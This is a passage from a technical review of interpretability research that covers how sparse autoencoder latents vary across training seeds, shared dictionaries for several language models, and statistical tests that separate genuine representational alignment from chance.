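By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, less than the 53% reported in EleutherAI's earlier account of this work. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, the share was 30%. Overlap fell as the dictionary or k grew, and rose with longer training. SAEs that used ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, which helps explain why they found over 90% overlap.

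Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained. Many unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description could predict with 86.5% accuracy when it fired. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would recognise.

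Using the same seed can cause the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. Close matches between its SAEs may partly come from this shared starting point, which may also explain why McCann's decoders match closely.

### What the low overlap means

The choice of matching algorithm hardly affects the result. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same overlap when they replaced one-to-one pairing with nearest-neighbour matching. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also compared the two algorithms and found that the sets of matched latents were 97.8% the same.

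The matching criterion affects the result much more. Paulo and Belrose's cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but both the encoder and the decoder had to meet it. Comparing activations can show more agreement. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained two SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B from different seeds and paired each latent with the one whose activations correlated most with its own. The median correlation was 0.77. This result comes from a different model and only one pair of seeds, but it suggests that many latents respond to much the same inputs even if their directions would fail the stricter test. Direct pairing also undercounts features that one SAE splits across several latents, while energy-weighted transport can detect them.

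A low cosine can also arise when two SAEs describe the same subspace with different axes. Suppose that four latents in one SAE point along the axes of a four-dimensional subspace, and four latents in another have these directions:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Every cosine between the two sets has an absolute value of 0.5, so none of the latents match at a threshold of 0.7, even though the two sets span the same subspace.

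Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 from different seeds. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

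Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching off a group of stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in part of the activation space. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions they occupy, was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. Some of this gap would appear even with random directions, because there were about five times as many stable latents. The subspace occupied by the unstable latents is also so large that two random subspaces of the same size would overlap considerably.

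Stronger evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions. A classifier trained on one SAE worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. SAEs trained with different seeds therefore learn unstable latents in a similar region, even though the individual latents differ.

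Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of directions can reproduce points in a plane, so the data do not determine which set an SAE should learn. The simulation does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

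When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the stable latents in the trained model reflect something the model learned. Automatically written descriptions did not reveal this difference, because latents from the random model could also score well.

The overlap is most likely low because SAEs recover a stable core and divide the remaining space differently, while strict matching rules make the disagreement look larger. The seed affects which latents an SAE learns in that remaining space, so a latent from a single run is weak evidence that the network uses that feature. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space, not as a complete list of the network's features.

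### Making SAEs more consistent

Longer training makes latents more stable, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of latents were still unstable. The type of SAE affected stability more than the amount of training did. The table compares SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
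|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. A ReLU SAE needs about three times as many active latents to match the accuracy of a TopK SAE with 32. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise, since it has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK with 64 active latents and explains nearly as much variance.

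Another option is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the latents that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable latents. The method requires training several SAEs first. The further training also made some latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

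Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M and matched latents across three seeds using Paulo and Belrose's rule. A latent is live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. The penalty raised the share of live latents found in different runs from under 2% to about 35%.

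Much of this increase comes from having fewer latents. Jedryszek and Crook report a count for only one setting, in which the penalty left 1,699 live latents and about 90% had collapsed. The number of shared latents still rose, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a similar number of latents would learn much the same features, but they did not test this. The baseline of under 2% is far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in a related model, so the penalty might help less with SAEs that are already more consistent.

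The penalty also appeared to improve steering. Among latents for which a language model could write a valid description, adding the latent's decoder direction to the activations had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. But 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid description, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 8.0%.

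### Early work on matching latents across models

Around 2024, researchers began to match SAE latents across language models by correlating the latents' activations on the same tokens. Wang and colleagues compared a Pythia transformer with Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in the other model, and they concluded that most features were similar across the two models.

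Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched latents are arranged in the same way in both SAEs. They paired each latent in one SAE with the most correlated latent in the other. They then built a matrix of decoder directions for each SAE, in which matching rows correspond to paired latents rather than to the same input, and compared the two matrices with SVCCA and RSA, which both ignore rotations.

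The scores were highest between middle layers. For one such pair of layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the latents were paired at random. RSA gave 0.195, compared with less than 0.001. A high SVCCA score with a much lower RSA score suggests that the paired directions are linearly related but the distances among directions differ between the two models.

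Groups of latents with related meanings also matched across models. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, and 228 pairs for time had a score of 0.59. Random pairing gave 0.15 for emotions and 0.05 for time, so chance scores are higher for smaller groups. Latents for countries scored 0.39 between the two Gemma models with 2 billion weights, which was not significantly higher than the score for random pairing.

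These results apply only to the pairs that Lan and colleagues kept. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained, but only 7% did for the Llama models. The filters raised the scores, and the filter for punctuation and similar tokens raised them considerably.

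Filtering out poorly matched pairs changes what the similarity score measures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and the other 800 have 0.1. The average over all pairs is 0.26, but keeping only the first 200 raises it to 0.9, which no longer describes the two dictionaries as a whole. Shuffling the remaining pairs would not reveal the problem, because even a very small set of correct pairs would score better than its shuffled version. A filtered score is therefore informative only alongside the share of latents that passed the filter.

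That share also depends on the quality of the SAEs. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2–4% of pairs passed the filters, compared with 20–30% for public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion. They also correlated latents over only 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would have fired only two or three times. Two unrelated latents that each fire only once, by chance on the same token, have a correlation of 1.

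Ognev and colleagues have since repeated this kind of matching on a larger scale. They trained an SAE on each of four language models and paired latents by their highest correlation over 100,000 text positions, without filtering by meaning. The median correlation across models was 0.45. The best-matched raw coordinates of the models correlated at 0.14, while the two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds reached 0.77.

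### Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary with latents shared by all the models, instead of matching separate dictionaries. Each latent then has an encoder direction and a decoder direction in every model. The main methods differ in how they choose the active latents.

A crosscoder computes a single set of latent activations from all the models at once:

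$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m E_m x_m+b\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_m=D_m f .$$

Here x<sub>m</sub> is the activation vector of model m on the shared input, E<sub>m</sub> and D<sub>m</sub> are that model's encoder and decoder weights, and b is a vector of offsets. A latent whose decoder vector is large in one model and close to zero in another may indicate a difference between them, so researchers often use crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version.

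For each training batch, a universal SAE (USAE) uses the encoder of one randomly chosen model to compute latent activations. Every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from them. SPARC computes separate latent activations for each model, sums them across models, and keeps the latents with the largest sums. It also trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations from the other models' latent activations.

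SharedSAE, the method of Ognev and colleagues, builds on SPARC. If a<sub>m</sub> lists the latent activations of model m before any selection, the latents that stay active are

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m\frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\Big).$$

Dividing by the length of each list gives every model equal weight in choosing the latents. Without this step, Gemma contributed 93% of the total in one test because its activations were much larger. The division affects only which latents are chosen, so each model keeps its original activation strengths. In about half of the training steps, the choice is based on just one randomly selected model, which prepares the SAE for use with one model at a time. Each decoder must then reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's latent activations and, after rescaling, from those of every other model.

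Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with 32,768 latents, 128 of them active at a time. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they extended a window of tokens for each model until all four windows contained the same text, then recorded the activation at the last token of each window. In 93% of cases, one token per model was enough.

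The table gives the average explained variance on unseen text. For SharedSAE and SPARC, only one model selected the latents. The last column shows the correlation between the same latent's activations in two models when each model selected its own latents. For separate SAEs, it uses the best match found afterwards.

| Method | Explained variance | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
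| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | not reported |

SharedSAE kept 96.6% of the explained variance of separate SAEs, and its correlations were 1.8 times as high. On a typical token, all four models independently selected the same 59 latents out of 128.

The median correlations of zero exaggerate the weakness of the other methods. When SPARC selected latents separately for each model, Gemma used 7,719 latents and OLMo used 31,097. Model pairs that included Gemma had median correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 on the latents that both used. The other pairs had a median of zero because most of the latents compared rarely fired. Ognev and colleagues also wrote their own versions of USAE and the crosscoder. For the correlations, they used a SPARC model trained for 8 passes through the data and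 a USAE trained for 32, while SharedSAE was trained for up to 62.

A shared dictionary might let researchers reuse one description of a latent in every model. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 latents by measuring how clearly a description identified each latent's activations. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 in one model averaged 0.85 over all four models. However, only 17% of the descriptions reached 0.9 in any model, and the average includes the models in which they did.

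### How much agreement comes from training

A crosscoder produces one set of activations for all models, so their agreement is perfect by design and reveals nothing about the networks. Selecting latents jointly has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose that a joint selection makes the same latent fire in two models on the same 1% of inputs, but its strengths in the two models are unrelated, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation over all inputs is still

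$$\frac{0.01-0.01^2}{0.01\times1.25-0.01^2}\approx0.80 ,$$

because both activations are zero on the other 99%. SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 with joint selection and zero when each model chose alone. SharedSAE's fell only from 0.90 to 0.79, so most of its agreement does not depend on joint selection during the test.

Some of the agreement still comes from the training objective. In a smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement to reconstruct each model from the others' latent activations. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap between the 50 inputs that most activated a latent in each model fell from 20 to 10. Explained variance hardly changed, falling from 94.5% to 94.3% of that of separate SAEs. Dictionaries can therefore describe the models equally well but agree to different extents, depending on the training objective. Training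 still encouraged some agreement even without the requirement, because the models selected latents jointly.

Some of SharedSAE's advantage over separate SAEs comes from removing the effect of the random seed. Its correlation of 0.79 between different models is slightly higher than the 0.77 between two separate SAEs trained on the same model. Two models cannot be more alike than a model is to itself, so the higher figure must partly reflect joint training, which makes all the models divide their activation spaces in the same way.

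Training alone cannot produce this agreement, however. When a model selects latents by itself on unseen text, its encoder has no access to the other models, so its selections can match theirs only if its own activations contain the necessary information. Ognev and colleagues also compared the decoder directions of the same latents in different models, using the same two measures as Lan and colleagues. SVCCA gave 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and RSA gave 0.31, compared with zero. This agreement is noticeably weaker, and it does not depend on which latents the models select.

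The objective also discourages features that only one model has. A latent that is useful for only one model still takes up one of the 128 active places in all four, and it cannot help reconstruct one model from another. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in a single model, and 21 of these belonged to Gemma. The models may have more features of their own than these 24, because such features may be part of the variance that SharedSAE fails to explain.

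Adding a new model to a finished dictionary avoids some of these problems, because the new model has no influence on what the latents represent. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the four models, froze it, and trained an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The added models reached 97–98% of the explained variance of a separate SAE, and the median correlation with the original models was again 0.79. Qwen3.5-2B, in which three quarters of the blocks use a different form of attention, also reached 97%. However, training still rewarded each new encoder for matching the latents that the original models had selected. The result therefore shows that the new model's activations contain the information needed to predict those latents, but not that a separate SAE would have found the same ones.

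### One pair of adapters per model

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) aligns the models before training an SAE. Each model gets two linear maps, or adapters: one into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions and one back out. All models share small non-linear networks that process activations as they enter and leave this space. The system learns to reconstruct each model's activations from its own and from those of the other models, and to place activations from the same text close together. This is a more flexible version of rotating several networks into one space and training a single SAE there.

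Kim and colleagues built the shared space from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, then froze it and trained a pair of adapters for OLMo-2-7B. Training on about 10,000 matching text positions was enough for OLMo's activations to retrieve the same text in another model 99.6% of the time. They also trained one SAE with 32,768 latents, 32 active at a time, on the original four models' activations in the shared space. On the same text, two models typically activated about 24 of the same 32 latents. Pairs that included OLMo had just as much overlap, although the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

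Training also produces much of this overlap, because the adapters bring activations for the same text close together and an SAE gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The overlap therefore measures how well the adapters work, not whether the models would have had the same latents without them.

The shared SAE also increased the models' prediction error 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as separate SAEs did. Kim and colleagues report that it retains 94–99% of the usefulness of a separate SAE, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. That percentage is high partly because zeros are so damaging that almost any reasonable reconstruction would score well.

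As when researchers filter pairs of latents, the high agreement here also describes only the models that passed a test beforehand. Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge regression between each of nine candidates and Llama, and kept a model only if it could retrieve the matching text more than half of the time. Four candidates succeeded at least 98.6% of the time, and the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, less than 5%. Ten more models joined the space successfully, but all came from the four families used to build it.

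A model that fails the test may still have shared features. SharedSAE worked with a smaller Gemma model from the same generation, both halfway through the network and near the end, once the models had equal influence on the choice of latents. A more flexible method might also align some of the models that Kim and colleagues rejected.

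## Testing whether an alignment is real and useful

All the methods in this report return a map or a list of matches, even for two networks that have nothing in common. Researchers therefore need tests that an accidental alignment would fail. The table lists seven such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out inputs | the fit extends beyond the inputs used to find it | whether a few dominant directions produce the score |
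| Comparison with shuffled pairings | the networks agree about the same inputs more than chance predicts | whether training produced the agreement |
| Comparison with untrained networks | training produced the agreement | whether it extends to fine detail |
| Retrieval | the map keeps individual inputs apart | whether most directions correspond |
| Reconstruction through the map | the map recovers most of the variation | whether faint features survive |
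| A probe or layer moved across networks | the second network can use the mapped activations | whether both networks rely on the same features |
| An intervention moved across networks | changing the feature has the same effect in both | whether this holds for other features and inputs |

### How well luck can score

Suppose we search 24,576 units of an unrelated network for the best match to one unit. Each correlation is zero apart from noise, but we keep the highest. If the activations are independent and normally distributed, the typical highest correlations are as follows.

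| Inputs | Best match for one unit | Best pair among all 24,576 × 24,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Rare latents are much more likely to match by chance. Suppose that every latent in two unrelated dictionaries fires on just one of 10,000 inputs. For a given latent in the first dictionary, there is then a 91% chance that at least one latent in the second fires on the same input, which gives a correlation of 1. The risk of a chance match depends more on how many times a latent fires than on the number of inputs.

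An unconstrained linear map can do even better by chance. A regression that predicts one unit from 400 unrelated units on 500 inputs explains about 80% of that unit's variance (an R² of 0.8). On new inputs, R² is about −4.1, far worse than predicting the mean. A rotation has less freedom, but with ten inputs per unit it still reaches a Procrustes score of about 0.27 on unrelated activations.

Testing on held-out inputs exposes all of these cases, provided that those inputs were not used to make any choices. If a researcher tries 20 ridge penalties and reports the best held-out score, that score is slightly inflated too, and the researcher needs a third set of inputs for the final test.

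### Shuffled pairings

Some scores, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) and neighbour overlap, do not fit a map between networks, so there is no map to test on held-out inputs. Neighbour overlap finds the k inputs nearest to each input in both networks and calculates the share they have in common. Shuffling the order of one network's inputs shows what these scores would be by chance.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give exact averages for shuffled pairs. For neighbour overlap, the average is k/(N − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. For linear CKA it is

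$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{N-1},$$

where PR, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions share the variance. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with participation ratios of 50 have a chance score of 0.05, and two with ratios of 500 have a chance score of 0.49. Larger networks can therefore look more similar simply because their activations spread over more directions.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct any similarity score in four steps:

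1. Calculate the score s with the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle one network's inputs and calculate the score again, for example 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only the top 5% of all these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. If the reported score is the highest over many pairs of layers, the test must repeat the whole search for each shuffle, using the same shuffle for every layer. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks and found that the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum did not remove this increase.

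Ordinary shuffling is too lenient a test when neighbouring rows resemble each other. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of the brain's electrical activity, instead shifts one whole recording by a random amount and wraps the end around to the beginning. This keeps the order within each recording but breaks the match between the two. Tokens from the same document pose a similar problem.

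Shuffling also helps choose the number of dimensions in a shared space. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) aligns the layers of a language model by multi-set CCA and keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of those obtained after shuffling.

### Untrained networks and simple baselines

Two networks can pass the shuffle test without having learned anything. Random weights tend to keep similar images close together, so the similarities between images will partly match across two untrained networks. The remedy is to repeat the whole comparison on untrained networks with the same architecture, each with its own seed.

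Using untrained networks as a control has changed conclusions in both directions. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, untrained networks often matched better than trained ones, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that far fewer SAE latents recurred in an untrained GPT-2 than in the trained model.

The raw inputs are another baseline. *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) combined the activations of five image networks and compared their 16 main directions across photographs, medical scans, satellite images and microscope images. The median similarity was 0.679, compared with 0.263 for the main directions of the pixels and 0.19 for random sets of 16 directions, so the pixels explain only part of the agreement. But all five networks were trained on ImageNet, and the test compares types of image within one combined space, so it is weaker evidence about any two of the networks.

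### Retrieval and reconstruction

Retrieval accuracy depends heavily on the number of candidates. Suppose a mapped activation is closer to its true counterpart than to any given wrong candidate 99.9% of the time, independently for each candidate. Retrieval then succeeds 97% of the time with 32 candidates, but less than 1% of the time with 5,000. A demanding test uses many candidates, including some that differ from the true counterpart only in detail.

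Reconstruction tests more of the space, but high-variance directions dominate the error. McCann's SAE, for example, reconstructed random noise almost as well as it reconstructed rotated activations. It therefore helps to report the error separately for high- and low-variance directions, and to check how much the network's predictions change when the reconstructed activations replace the originals.

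Dominant directions can also make a baseline uninformative. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a test that compared learned directions with random ones drawn with the same covariance as the activations. In a Qwen model, the participation ratio was 1.0, meaning that one coordinate held nearly all the variance. Almost every random direction pointed along that coordinate, so the baseline was close to its maximum and no learned direction could clearly beat it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the participation ratio to 39 and solved the problem.

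### Moving a probe or a layer

If a probe trained on one network still works after we map it to another, the map preserves the one direction that the probe uses. To interpret the probe's accuracy on the second network, we need to compare it with the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that network, and with the accuracy of the original probe when we move it using a map fitted to shuffled pairs.

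Model stitching tests more directions at once. It feeds the output of the first network's early layers into the second network's later layers through a small connecting map, then measures the combined network's accuracy. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that early convolutional layers are easier to exchange than later ones, according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026).

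*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether two spaces are interchangeable, but the result depends on how researchers train the connecting map. A map trained on the task can learn the task. Near the end of a ten-class image classifier, for example, the map only needs to preserve which class is likely, so stitching can succeed even if one network recognises animals by texture and the other by shape. A stricter version fits the map to the second network's activations without using the labels, then freezes it.

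### Do similarity scores track behaviour?

Stitching tests one map at a time, but researchers have also tested whether similarity scores in general reflect how networks behave. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) began by requiring that a measure detect the loss of important information and not exaggerate the effect of a new random seed.

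Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) failed the second requirement. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT language model was further from layer 7 of a BERT trained from another seed than from any other layer in its own network. CKA failed the first requirement. Ding and colleagues deleted the last layer's directions one at a time, starting with those of lowest variance, until the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the directions, and a sentiment probe's accuracy fell from 80% to 63%. With Procrustes, they had to delete about 85%, which left accuracy at 70%, and with PWCCA about 55%, which left it at 75%.

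CKA can barely change even when a layer loses many low-variance directions. Suppose a layer has one direction of length 10 and 99 directions of length 1. Deleting the 99 shorter directions removes half of the variance, but CKA falls only to 0.995 because it squares the variances, which widens the already large gap between them. The Procrustes score falls to 0.71.

Ding and colleagues then chose the most accurate network in each group as a reference. They ranked the other networks by their distance from the reference and by their difference from it in accuracy, and correlated the two rankings.

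| What varies between BERT models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment, with a probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted directions | sentiment, with a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
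| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, though it rarely came first. Procrustes, CKA and PWCCA were all poor at predicting how separately trained networks differ on unusual inputs. Procrustes and CKA did no better on image networks tested with corrupted pictures, and Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA there because there were fewer inputs than units.

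*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests on graph, language and image networks. Two tests check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy and in individual predictions. Three check whether the scores can group networks by how they were trained, for instance on true or random labels. The last checks whether pairs of distant layers get lower similarity scores than pairs of neighbouring layers.

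No measure did well everywhere. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. A form of neighbour overlap ranked first for images. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, and CCA-based measures were weaker overall. For BERT on sentiment, the correlation with differences in accuracy had the wrong sign for all three measures reported here: −0.06 for CKA, −0.14 for Procrustes and −0.33 for PWCCA.

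Dividing each matrix by its norm before computing the Procrustes distance also lowered the score for BERT on the random-label test from 0.86 to 0.49, so the overall size of the activations evidently helped to identify models that had memorised random labels. Apart from the comparison of distant and neighbouring layers, the ReSi tests use only the last hidden layer, so the rankings may not apply to middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

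### The dispute over convergence

Chance correction became central to a 2026 debate about whether networks are growing more alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues had proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, on which neighbour overlap between image and language models rose with the language model's ability.

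Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models with their correction for chance. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

Koepke and colleagues replied that those neighbours are not very close. Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, so two models can share neighbours just by placing cars near cars. When they increased the number of candidates to 15 million, overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between two image models or two language models was still 0.35 to 0.62. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the candidates, overlap between image and language models was stable.

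The low figure is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. But it shows that image and language models agree mostly on broad categories. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies confused two distinctions, one between local and global structure and the other between which inputs are related and how far apart they are. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all inputs, as a global measure of which inputs are related. After correction for chance, the overlap between two models' trees also rose with the models' ability, but the trend was weaker when the lengths of the shared links had to agree.

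That weakening is partly due to how strict the requirement was. At a strict setting, a 1% difference in length reduced a link's weight to 0.37, and about 6% of the original score remained. At a milder setting, where it took a 10% difference to reduce the weight by about as much, 35–39% remained. Shi and colleagues also found that about 88% of the links shared by two trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure, though meant to be global, mostly repeats a local one.

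They also questioned the correction itself. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and a large model's scores 0.50, with chance thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30. After correction, the small model scores 0.33 and the large one 0.29, which reverses their order. The large model's higher threshold may come from a layer that has a large participation ratio but isn't the best-matching layer. In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either in the middle or at the end, the corrected trend with language-model size kept its original direction.

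It is therefore still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges. Choosing layers in advance, or using a version of CKA with a chance level of zero, would avoid the problem with the maximum. The dispute mainly concerns comparisons between image and language models. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models agreed closely even on the arrangement of captions within one category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Researchers aligning two language models can expect much more shared detail than those aligning a language model with an image model.

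### Removing matched latents

None of these scores shows whether changing a matched feature has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of an image network. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, both of which have 12 layers, and paired latents one to one by decoder cosine. The test has three steps:

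1. Subtract one latent's contribution from the layer's activations, run the remaining layers, and record how the output changes.
2. Do the same with its partner from the other SAE.
3. Divide the squared difference between the two changes by the squared size of the first.

The error is 0 when the two effects are identical and 1 when the partner has no effect. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25. Each row of the table covers 2,560 pairs. A strong match has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

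| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Strong matches | Strong matches that passed | All pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 59% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,301 | 80% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 89% | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 79% | 41% |

Li used the second row to develop the test, so it is weaker evidence than the other rows. But it lets us compare depths with the same number of latents, and the share that passed rose from 12% in the middle of DINOv2 to 41% near the end.

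Most of that rise comes from an increase in strong matches. If 80% of the strong matches at layer 6 had passed, the total would still have been only 16%. The SAEs at layer 6 were also very dense, with 552 active latents per token, and sparser SAEs might agree better. With only two depths, the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of SAE quality.

As controls, Li drew partners from an SAE with random decoder directions and, separately, shuffled the partners. No latent passed in either case. Replacing a latent with a weighted combination of latents from the other SAE raised the number of passes at layer 6 only from 304 to 345, so feature splitting explains few of the failures.

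### Why similar activation does not guarantee similar effect

Two latents can fire on the same inputs and still add different vectors to the layer. Li shows that the error at the layer itself is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho ,$$

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations, and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. All three must be close to 1. If c and ρ are both 0.95 and r is 1, the error is 0.195 and the pair passes at this layer. If c and ρ are both 0.7, the error is 1.02, so removing the partner is a slightly worse imitation than removing nothing. If the directions and activation patterns match perfectly but the second latent is twice as strong, the error is 1.

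A high decoder cosine alone is also not enough to validate an alignment. Li copied each SAE and reassigned its encoder weights to different latents, which left every decoder cosine at exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Two latents that match closely at one layer can still have different effects further into the network. Suppose that removing one latent subtracts the vector (1, 0) and removing its partner subtracts (1, 0.3). The squared error is 0.09. If the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 5, the changes become (1, 0) and (1, 1.5), and the squared error rises to 2.25. For one pair of latents from DINOv2, the error was 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and the increase persisted on independent images.

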